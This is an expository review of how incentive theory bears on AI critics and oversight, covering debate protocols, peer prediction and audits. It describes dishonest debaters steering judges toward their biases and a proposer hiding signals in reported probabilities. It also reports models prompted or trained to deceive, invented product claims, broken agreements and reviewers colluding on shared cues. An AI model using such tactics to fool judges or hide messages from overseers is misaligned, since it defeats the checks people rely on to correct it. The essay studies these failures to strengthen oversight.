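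Human readers are often not sceptical enough about information that is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple version of the disclosure game with people. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, roughly as the theory predicts. But without repeated feedback, many receivers assumed the withheld information was better than it was, so senders gained by hiding it.

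A rival can partly make up for a reader's lack of skepticism. In a 1986 paper, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and John Roberts asked when competition between informed parties brings out the truth. Suppose a program passes seven tests and fails three. The proposer shows only the seven passes, and a reader who takes them at face value approves the program. If a critic who wants the program rejected shows the three failures, even this reader has the full record. A sophisticated reader wouldn't have needed the critic, because the missing results would already have made them suspicious.

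Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties can protect a naive reader when their interests are sufficiently opposed, though competition alone isn't generally enough. Whenever the reader is about to make a mistake, someone who knows better must gain by presenting the evidence against it. Two critics that share a bias will leave out the same facts. Opposition also doesn't help if neither side has found the flaw, or if the reader can't tell real evidence from invented evidence. This last problem is serious for language models, because the theory assumes that evidence is never false.

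### Why critics inflate, and how far readers can correct for it

Many criticisms fall between cheap talk and fully verifiable evidence. The reader may have no way to verify "this is a severe flaw" on the spot, but the critic could still be penalised later for exaggerating, for example with a lower reward in training if an audit finds the exaggeration. Navin Kartik analysed this case in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009).

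Take a flaw with a true severity θ on a scale from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. The critic reports r, and the reader responds with a, the severity the reader then expects. The critic gains 1 for every point by which the response rises, and pays a penalty that grows with the square of the exaggeration, so its payoff is

$$a - \tfrac{1}{4}(r-\theta)^2$$

If the reader can work out the true severity from the report, the critic must gain nothing by imitating the report for a slightly worse flaw. That imitation would raise the response at a rate of 1, so the penalty must rise at the same rate:

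$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[r(\theta)-\theta]\;r'(\theta) = 1, \qquad r(0)=0$$

In the solution, the critic reports a harmless flaw honestly and exaggerates more as flaws become more severe, with the exaggeration approaching 2 points. Near the top of the scale, the critic runs out of higher scores to report.

| True severity | Reported severity | Reader's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1 |
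| 4 | 5.9 | 4 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 6 |
| 6.8 to 10 | 10 | 8.4 |

For flaws with a severity below 6.8, the exaggeration doesn't deceive the reader, who knows how to correct for it. A critic that reports a severity of 6 as 8.0 incurs almost a full unit in penalties and gets the same response that an honest report would get from a trusting reader. But the critic can't stop exaggerating on its own, because a reader used to inflated reports would take an honest "6" to mean about 4. Above 6.8, every flaw gets the maximum score, so the reader can't distinguish a bad flaw from a catastrophic one.

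As with cheap talk, a reader can correct for exaggeration only if they know how large it is. A private benchmark like the one Bertomeu models makes this harder, because a sender that sticks closely to it can pass on the benchmark's errors instead of the truth. Two AI reviewers with different training might use "critical" for quite different levels of severity, so a reader who applied the same discount to both would misread at least one. Even separate discounts would go out of date whenever the developer retrained the model.

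### An objection from a friend

So far the critic has wanted the reader to think the work is worse than it is. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert considered an adviser who shares the decision maker's leaning, and concluded that such an adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. The decision maker learns little when the adviser recommends what they both already favor, but a recommendation against that leaning is strong evidence.

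Suppose two critics are equally good at telling flawed work from sound work, each with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.8. One is friendly and objects only when the evidence is overwhelming, while the other is hostile and objects on slight suspicion. As before, 30% of the work is wrong.

| | Friendly critic | Hostile critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 40% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 44% |
| Chance of error after an objection | 90% | 48% |
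| Chance of error after no objection | 21% | 4% |

A reader who rejects work only when it is more likely wrong than right should consult the friendly critic. Even if the hostile critic objects, the chance of error is just under 50%, so this reader would accept the work either way. But a reader who accepts work only when the chance of error is below 10% should consult the hostile critic, because its approval is the only message in the table that leaves the chance of error that low.

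People seem to give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than when he argued for weaker ones. If a language model's training rewarded finding fault, its objections don't deserve this extra weight, even if its developer calls it "supportive".

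### When a model criticises itself

The model that proposed a piece of work is the critic most inclined to favor it, so in theory its objections should count for more than anyone else's. That holds only if staying silent would have scored better by the standard its training rewarded.

A proposer that always wants approval never admits a serious fault, just as a critic that always wants the work rejected never calls it sound. Farrell and Rabin give the example of an applicant who wants a demanding job whether or not she can do it. The employer would believe her if she said "my ability is low", so she never says it.

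When a model admits a serious fault, something must have outweighed its incentive to hide it. Its training may have penalised false claims of success, or rewarded it for getting the fault repaired. It may also have learned that graders usually find such faults anyway. In each case the admission is informative because the model has less reason to make it about sound work. Developers can also remove the penalty for confessing. The admission then no longer goes against the model's interest, so it is credible only if the model is rewarded for accuracy.

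The remaining possibility is that the model lost nothing by admitting the fault. This is most likely when the fault is small. Milgrom's paper includes a version of the sales game in which the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A model that has to name one fault in its own work would likewise name the mildest. Suppose the work has three faults, each equally likely to have any severity from 0 to 1, and the model admits to the mildest, which has severity 0.2. A reader who knows there are three faults should expect the other two to average 0.6, but a reader who doesn't know this may think the admitted fault is the worst.

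Admitting a weakness can also make a message more persuasive. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues played American soldiers one of two radio programmes arguing that the war with Japan would be long. One programme gave only arguments for this view, and the other also mentioned arguments against it. The two-sided programme worked better on soldiers who had initially disagreed, while the one-sided programme worked better on those who already agreed. In 1999 Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of many later experiments on two-sided messages. Messages that raised an objection and refuted it were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that raised an objection without answering it were generally less persuasive. In advertising, however, leaving the objection unanswered made the message more credible without making it less persuasive.

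A model trained on readers' approval could learn to mention a limitation and explain it away, whatever the quality of its answer. Suppose that careful human authors mention a limitation in 60% of their work and careless ones in 20%. A reader who starts out 50% sure that an author is careful should be 75% sure after reading a stated limitation. If a model adds a limitation to 95% of its answers, good and bad alike, a reader who starts out 50% sure that an answer is good should stay at 50%. But a reader who interprets the limitation as if a human author had written it will still move to 75%.

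Developers can test for this by showing judges the same answers with and without the admission. If the admission raises the judges' approval, it serves the model's interest and deserves no extra credit for candour. The result may depend on who is judging. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of bias in AI peer review, mentions earlier research that found AI reviewers biased against honest disclosure of limitations. An admission would lower approval from a judge with that bias, which would make it more credible, but training the model to win that judge's approval would teach it to stop making such admissions.

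## What the proofs about debate guarantee

Rivals with opposed interests can protect a reader who can check their evidence, but nobody has time to check all of a long proof or a large program. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which the judge has to check only a small part. Two models see the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one model gains exactly what the other loses.

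In the debates Irving and colleagues propose, each statement has to answer the one before it. In one example, two models debate where someone should go on vacation, and the first says Alaska while the second says Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A model that switches to a new suggestion, such as Hawaii, loses. The judge therefore follows a single line of argument and never sees the many other considerations. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine where that is true.

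### One path through the tree

In the clearest example, the question is how many prime numbers lie below some very large number. The same method works for a small number. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose the proposer claims there are seven. It must then say how many lie in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false, and the critic challenges one of them.

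| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | True count | How the proposer splits it | Critic challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and the critic wins. The judge has done four additions and tested one number. If the range held 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, too many for anyone to count, the debate would take 100 rounds, but the judge would still test only one number.

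The critic has to challenge a false count. If it had challenged the claim that there are four primes from 0 to 7, which is true, the proposer could have defended that claim at every step and won. A proposer that starts with the true total never has to state a false count, so the critic can't beat it. This critic has the same incentive to get every answer rejected as the critic whose verdicts were worthless in the cheap-talk model. But it must choose a specific claim for the judge to check, and it wins only if that claim is false.

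### What the 2018 theorem states

The theorem concerns which questions a limited judge can settle with the models' help. It treats the judge as a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, such programs can settle the class of questions called P. If one model supplies an answer with evidence, they can settle NP, the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a program can check quickly. In a debate, the answer to question q is "yes" exactly when

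$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \ldots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, the proposer has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the critic replies (x₁), the proposer has a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge H accepts. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer in polynomially many steps. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns.

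The theorem assumes that both models have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It guarantees only that a suitable judge exists for each problem, not that a particular person could judge a particular question. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and leave open whether training would lead models to play optimally.

### A flaw that nobody can find

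Real models have limited computing power, which creates the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest proposer can break an easy question into hard pieces so that everyone knows there is a mistake but nobody can say where. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after it came up in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly.

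Suppose the proposer claims that a composite number is prime. The proposer divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. One of the ten claims is false, but the critic would have to factor the number to know which. If the critic instead guesses a range each round, and the proposer splits that range into ten again, the chance that the critic's range still contains the divisor after six rounds is one in a million.

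This critic has every incentive to name the flaw but can't. The judge can't solve this by accepting "there is a flaw somewhere" as a winning objection, because the critic would then say it about every answer.

One solution is to make the proposer write out every step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, the critic can stop the proposer at any step it thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. The model arguing for the correct answer then has the higher expected payoff, even if its computing power is limited. The drawback is that the proposer has to write out the complete argument. For a program, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to writing documentation thorough enough to address every plausible criticism in advance.

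### Betting on where the error is

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short path through the tree but no longer requires the critic to locate the flaw. The critic only has to estimate how likely each piece is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The proposer answers the question yes or no. The critic gives a probability that the right answer is yes, and the proposer earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
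2. The proposer says whether the critic's probability is too low, about right or too high, and breaks the question into subclaims that would settle it.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims, including for combinations of them.
4. If these new probabilities imply a different answer from the critic's earlier one, the proposer gains if it named the right direction and loses if it named the wrong one. The critic's payoff is the reverse.
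5. The proposer picks a subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim as the question. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the critic's new probabilities.

In the example of the secret primes, the critic can say that the number is certainly not prime and that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of being free of divisors. These estimates are consistent if the critic adds that exactly one range contains a divisor. If the proposer bets that 90% is too low for some range and a human then checks that range, the proposer gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so it gains nothing on average. To do better, it would have to know something about where the divisor is.

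Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy the proposer adopts, some critic can hold its average payoff to

$$\frac{\text{share of questions answered correctly}}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where d is the number of levels in the argument, ρ measures how fragile the argument may be, and η is an error that the critic can shrink by computing more. An honest proposer with a suitable argument is sure of an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), so answering correctly pays best. This guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

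The critic needs more computing power than the proposer, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This term is 64 for two subclaims but over a billion for ten, so the protocol suits arguments that split into a few pieces at a time. The proof constructs the critic's probabilities by correcting them wherever the proposer could distinguish them from the true answers. Nobody could run this procedure, because it requires knowing those answers. The proof shows that a good enough critic exists, but training would have to find it some other way.

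### Correct arguments that lose

The protocol works for honest proposers only if their arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The definition of stability in the paper's first version, from 2025, left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

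Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Overturning it requires flaws in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion needs all ten of its steps to be true, an error in any one of them overturns it, so ρ is 10, and for a proof with 1,000 essential steps ρ is 1,000.

Long chains of reasoning therefore lose even when they are correct. A dishonest critic can give each of ten true steps a 90% chance of being correct and insist that exactly one is false, just as the honest critic did with the secret primes. A human who checks one step will find it true, but that would also happen nine times in ten if one step were false. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both. This avoids approving flawed arguments but also rejects correct ones that depend on many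 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and debate the rest.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), published in October by four of these researchers, describes a simpler protocol. The critic can either show that the argument is too fragile, in which case the proposer loses, or pick a subclaim at random. Suppose the proposer reports that 66 of 99 papers support a claim. If most of the papers actually oppose it, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported, so a random pick finds one 26% of the time. If the proposer had reported 50 of 99, a single misreported paper could change the result, and a random pick might find it only 2% of the time.

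A proposer with a wrong answer loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and d, the number of levels, is 5, this is about 1 in 1,000, so catching the error with 95% probability could take about 3,000 debates. Checking the whole tree requires examining 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion. An honest proposer with a stable argument never loses, so honesty is the best strategy on every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it relies only on people's judgments and has no access to the process that produces them.

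### When the judge is wrong

These proofs treat the human's verdict on the last claim as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, studied a reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes while questioning a single model. As with a panel that rejects work after a single objection, more checks stop more false claims but also more true ones. If a false claim passes each check half the time and a true one passes 95% of the time, five checks let through 3% of false claims and 77% of true ones, and ten let through 0.1% and 60%.

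Random mistakes are easier to deal with than systematic ones. If judges err independently on 20% of claims, the majority of 15 judges will be wrong only 0.4% of the time. Asking again doesn't help with systematic errors, and Irving (2025) argues in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that a debate must withstand these too. Commenting on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what error rate to allow for.

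A low average error rate may not be enough, because the debaters influence which claim the judge has to decide. If judges wrongly believe 1% of false claims, a dishonest proposer can try to arrange its argument so that the false step falls within that 1%. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata analysed this danger in a 2026 paper on judge hacking. They showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that judges must be reliable on the worst claims a debater can steer them to, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). People have biases that debaters can exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges explained 196 verdicts on debates in which one side used a biased argument, and 62% of those verdicts favoured that side.

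Voudouris and colleagues suggest diverse juries as a remedy. The idea goes back to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* covers later versions with more realistic assumptions. Diversity matters because a jury whose members share a bias can do worse than a single juror. If the bias makes each of seven jurors right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 29% of the time. Similarly, Carro and colleagues found that when most of a panel of identical AI judges held the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error and adding judges didn't help.

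The way a panel combines its scores can protect against a few bad judges. According to *RoPoLL*, a theoretical study of AI juries, a single corrupted judge can skew a simple average without limit, while a more robust average can tolerate the corruption of up to half the panel. Neither method would correct a bias that most of the judges share.

Another approach is to give the judge an easier task. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a proof, under its own assumptions, that weak judges can't reliably settle complex disputes between adversaries. It proposes that the models resolve their disagreements or agree on the exact point at issue, which the judge then verifies. But cooperating models may have less reason to expose each other's errors.

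Anyone who wants to rely on debate for safety has to defend an assumption about people as well as a theorem. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, assume that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions people judge. A developer would also have to show that training had come close to the equilibrium the theorem describes.

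### What honest play leaves open

Even when a perfect judge reaches the correct verdict, the models have a lot of freedom in how they argue. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a model can usually win with many different arguments. It can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and what order to put them in, and it can use those choices for a purpose unrelated to the question.

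In the doubly-efficient protocol, a proposer can leak information through the probabilities it reports for each step of a computation. The judge can only estimate these probabilities by sampling, so it has to tolerate small errors. If it accepts errors of up to half a percentage point, the proposer could report a true probability of 50% as 50.4% to signal "yes" to some unrelated question, or as 49.6% to signal "no". The information leaked grows with the square of the distortion and in proportion to the number of rounds, so halving the distortion leaves the total leak unchanged if the debate is four times as long. Holland and colleagues propose that the critic also look for distortions that persist over many rounds, which would limit this kind of leak but not rule out others.

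The judge's final check makes the verdict informative, and the rest of the transcript is talk that determines what the judge checks. In the prime-counting game, the critic challenges something whether or not the proposer is lying, so the challenge alone is as uninformative as an objection from a critic that flags everything. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the critic can even choose a statement to challenge without knowing whether it is false. The models' statements matter because they commit each side to a claim that the judge can test. Zhang and colleagues' rules make the same distinction by counting passed checks, but not clarifications, as evidence. In Irving and colleagues' one experiment, two programs argued over a handwritten digit by revealing pixels, which they couldn't fake, and the accuracy of a simple classifier that saw six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. If the judge couldn't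 test the final claim at all, debate would be cheap talk between a proposer that always benefits from approval and a critic that always benefits from rejection, and a rational judge would ignore both.

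## Language models in economic communication games

Cheap talk theory assumes that senders choose whichever message gives them the highest payoff. To test whether language models do this, researchers give a model a private fact and a payoff rule, then record what it writes.

### Models exaggerate by a fixed amount

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) turns Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game into a benchmark. The prompt gives a language model a number between 0 and 1 and a payoff rule under which it does best when the reader's response exceeds that number by b, the bias. The model then sends the reader one short message. The experiment produced 39,569 messages from eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at five levels of bias.

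The table compares the messages with the most informative equilibrium that theory allows. A score of 1 means the message reveals which twentieth of the scale contains the number, and 0 means it reveals nothing. The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias b | Most grades possible | Informativeness in theory | Informativeness of the models |
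|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly reported the number plus their bias, b, instead of using grades. With a bias of 0.12, they reported 0.40 as 0.52. They stopped after this first step, although in theory the reader's corrections would drive the exaggeration ever higher. They behaved almost the same whether the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff or to be honest. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

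The reader in this experiment was a statistical program that learned from each model's messages what its numbers meant, so it could undo the exaggeration. With such a reader, a sender loses only b² by revealing everything, or 0.014 at a bias of 0.12, but would lose 0.050 by using the two grades from the theory. The results therefore don't show that the models gave up payoff to be honest. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't show what models would do if vague messages earned them more. The messages the models sent would lead a trusting reader to overestimate every number by b.

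Some of the models could produce the theoretical grades when told how many there were. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct grade in 84–99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, while the four models without extended reasoning never did. When given an impossibly high number of grades, Gemini still used the true grades in 9–35% of its messages, which suggests that it had worked them out. GPT-5.5 almost never did, so it may only have been fitting a familiar formula to whatever number it received.

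The planned analysis missed this ability at first because it treated "Interval 7" as the number 7, on the same scale as the ends of the intervals. So it scored GPT-5.5's messages at 0.17 for the smallest bias, while a program that could interpret intervals scored them at 0.54.

### Free messages with and without a control

In games where two models act at the same time, a message can help them coordinate even if neither knows anything the other doesn't. To measure the effect, researchers need to run the same games without messages.

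Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran 19,200 ten-round games between small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The four types of game ranged from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, to one where cooperating is always best. In half of the games, each player could send one sentence before every move. Players without messages changed their move between rounds 63.8% of the time, compared with 18.9% for players with messages. Most of this difference came from two models that, without messages, switched back and forth almost every round. Messages also raised the average payoff by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round, on a scale from 0 to 5.

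This experiment measured steadiness, not honesty, so a player that promised to cooperate and then betrayed its partner in every round would count as perfectly steady. Lore and Heydari (2026) also found steadier play with messages in an earlier study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, even though they told players that messages were not binding and warned them to treat messages with caution.

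Players had more to tell each other in the negotiation game in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026). Two models draw on a shared supply of materials, and each has private projects that need a particular mix. Each sends up to five messages, then both place their orders at the same time. If the orders exceed the supply of any material, both get nothing. When the players' best plans conflicted, pairs earned 18.0% of the best possible joint reward without messages and 63.2% with them. When the plans were compatible, pairs earned 56.8% without messages and 87.2% with them.

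An AI judge found that the models abandoned agreements in 17.1% of rounds, though its labels matched human ones only moderately well. Some models seemed to forget their own proposal and worked out a new order from scratch. Others proposed a plan, got their partner's consent and then switched to an order that offered them a higher reward. The first failure looks like inability and the second like a response to incentives. In the one pairing Yao and colleagues tested where both players could see each other's projects from the start, the rate of abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%.

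### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Someone has to know the truth, or find it out later, to pay a critic for being right. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way around this called peer prediction, which pays a reviewer according to how well its report helps to predict another reviewer's report. One common version of the score is

$$\log \Pr(\text{other report} \mid \text{my report}) - \log \Pr(\text{other report})$$

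Take two reviewers with the rates of critic B, who flags 70% of flawed programs and 10% of sound ones, and suppose that 30% of programs are flawed. If the reviewers err independently, the second flags 28% of all programs, but 55% of those that the first has flagged and 17.5% of those that it has passed. The first reviewer's scores are then:

| First reviewer's report | Second says "flawed" | Second says "sound" |
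|---|---|---|
| "Flawed" | +0.68 | −0.47 |
| "Sound" | −0.47 | +0.14 |

If the first reviewer has seen a flaw, its expected score is +0.16 for reporting it and −0.20 for hiding it. If it has seen none, its expected score is +0.03 for answering "sound" and −0.27 for answering "flawed". Honest reporting therefore has the higher expected score in both cases, if the second reviewer is also honest. A reviewer that flagged every program would lose 0.15 per program on average.

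Peer prediction depends on rewarding agreement on a rare verdict more than agreement on a common one. Suppose that only 3% of programs are flawed, and that a reviewer who has seen a flaw should expect a 21% chance that the other reviewer will flag the program too. If all agreement were rewarded equally, the reviewer would hide the flaw and call the program sound, as a critic worried about its reputation might. Under peer prediction, it still does slightly better by reporting the flaw.

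Qiu, Carroll and Allen applied this idea to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (January 2026). Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, calculates how probable one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer in view. The model that gave the other answer scores higher the more its answer raises that probability. The expert doesn't have to judge which answer is right.

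For the training experiment, the team first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive, and made 120,000 pairs of one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer. Training the deceptively trained model to prefer the high-scoring answer in each pair restored most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. This method also worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

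The claim that the method resists deception rests on a second set of tests, which measured how well its scores distinguished honest from deceptive answers. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction did better as the gap widened, and it still worked when the models were over 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it is shown because it can't solve the problem itself, so honest answers help its predictions more and deceptive ones harm them more. Most of these tests used models prompted to deceive, but the pattern also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through training on human feedback.

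The scores were much weaker evidence that an individual answer was correct. Their correlation with correctness was at best 0.19, with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, and fell to −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. An ordinary AI judge of that size reached 0.24. Averaged by subject, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer would therefore need some questions with known answers to learn which expert to use and in which subjects to trust it.

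### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Peer prediction rewards reports that predict each other, even if they are unrelated to the truth. Suppose half of all programs are longer than 500 lines and both reviewers flag exactly those programs. Each report then predicts the other perfectly and scores 0.69, about ten times the 0.07 that honest reviewers average in the example above. Neither reviewer could score higher by switching to honest reports while the other kept flagging long programs.

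Qiu and colleagues cite a proof that no equilibrium has a higher payoff than the honest one. But the proof assumes that each participant reports either its own answer or a distorted version of it, so it doesn't cover participants who base their reports on something else they can all see, such as the length of a program.

Copies of one model have the same habits, so training them on this score could strengthen whichever shared habit made their reports easiest to predict, even if the reviewers didn't conspire. The score would also reward any mistakes that AI reviewers tend to share. Using different models should help with habits peculiar to one model, and Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction still worked with answers from different model families. But different models can respond to the same obvious cue.

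Their closest test of collusion varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones when at least half the group was deceptive. Results were better with a smaller expert, but still mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. The deceptive copies were told to deceive, so the test doesn't show whether models trained on the score would discover a shared cue on their own.

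Peer prediction also assumes that reviewers gain nothing else from what they report. A critic that was also rewarded for getting work rejected might accept a lower peer-prediction score to earn that reward. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) reject the method for this reason in *Evidence Markets*. They propose a market where people bet on a question and submit evidence about it. A bettor who reviewed the evidence would want to approve only what supported their own bet, and peer-prediction payments large enough to outweigh such bets could be very expensive.

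### Stakes, penalties and audits

Hossain and colleagues propose staked disputes. An AI judge first accepts or rejects a piece of evidence and gives its reasons. For a limited time, anyone can bid for the right to challenge the decision by putting up a stake and writing a counter-argument. The judge then decides again. If it reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward, and otherwise loses the stake.

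If the stake is 4 and the reward is 1, a challenge is worthwhile only if the judge is more than 80% likely to reverse its decision. This discourages careless objections. But because the reward depends on what the judge decides, a challenger earns as much for persuading the judge to reverse a correct decision as for correcting a mistake. Hossain and colleagues admit that the judge remains a single point of failure, and they propose the scheme without testing it on models.

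*Credibility Governance*, by He, Feng and colleagues (2026), compares ways of weighting opinions in a simulation with 100 AI agents. The agents divide resources between two rival scientific theories, and 70 of them start out favouring the one that the simulation treats as false. The proposed rule gives more influence to agents with high credibility scores. Under this rule, the group recovered from its initial error faster than when votes were equal or weighted by stakes. However, an agent gains credibility when support grows for the theory it has backed, whether or not that theory is true. He, Feng and colleagues note that the rule can fail if opinion is driven by coordination rather than evidence. Agents who all followed the same misleading cue would raise each other's scores, which is the same weakness that peer prediction has.

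A reputation penalty can draw on complaints from people outside the group. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write product listings in competition with other sellers. Even when told to be honest, the models invented product features in 63–80% of cases. The researchers then lowered a seller's rating and sales when simulated buyers complained more often than mistakes alone would explain. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty that counted every complaint.

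The penalty alone barely changed how much the models invented. They invented less when each drop in rating was followed by a note telling the seller to reconsider what might have caused it. When the note stayed in the prompt for later rounds, the share of a seller's added claims that were invented fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in two others. When the note was not kept, sellers went back to inventing features once their rating recovered.

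Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because a generic note sent at the same times had no effect. But they never sent the real note at those times to sellers who faced no penalty. They also report that when the note appeared every round, sellers became more honest even if lying carried no penalty. The wording of the note may therefore explain much of the change.

An audit can impose a penalty without waiting for complaints. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) had one copy of GPT-4.1 propose trades and another approve or reject them. The trader attached a few claims that a program could check, such as whether the risk was within the limit, along with a short explanation. If V is the trader's gain from getting a bad trade approved and L is its loss if caught, then misreporting doesn't pay when

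$$p\,(V + L) \ge V$$

where p is the chance of detection. (This leaves out the small cost of writing the explanation.)

With these claims attached, the risk manager approved more than 96% of borderline trades that obeyed the rules, and 9% or fewer without them. The experiment's design produced most of this gap, because the procedure rejected most borderline trades that came without claims. The experiment had no condition with only a free-text explanation, so it can't show how much the checkable format contributed.

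The results don't show that audits deterred lying. In the test with the strongest temptation, V was 2 and L was 1, so deterrence required a detection chance of at least two-thirds, but audits took place only 30% of the time. Misreporting would have been profitable on average, yet only 0.4% of approved trades broke the rules. In the standard setting, the figure stayed below 1% even without audits. GPT-4.1 apparently rarely cheated when it could, so the experiment is weak evidence of how audits would affect a model that cheated more often.

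### Reputation for something that can restart

A reputation deters cheating only if its owner would be worse off without it. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an AI agent that can build a good reputation, cheat its customers once and start again under a new identity. A better reputation brings in more business, which increases both what the agent would lose by cheating and what it could steal.

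Suppose an agent earns 10 a month honestly and could steal 50. If a new identity costs 5 and the agent needs two months without income to rebuild its reputation, cheating costs it 25, so stealing is profitable. If rebuilding takes a year, cheating costs it 125, and the agent does better by staying honest. A stake of 30, which the agent forfeits if it cheats, would make honesty the better choice even in the two-month case. But Gatta and colleagues point out that stakes also make honest work more expensive, which may affect how much effort the agent puts into it.

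It is less clear how a fine would affect a language model. A fixed model doesn't change when its account loses money, so the loss can affect its criticism only if the prompt mentions it, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, or if a developer later uses it in training. Otherwise the fine affects whoever runs the model, and they may find it easier to open a new account than to improve the model.

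A model's track record can help the reader even if it doesn't deter false alarms, because false alarms from one copy of the model help predict those from another until the developer changes the model.

### From stated payoffs to real criticism

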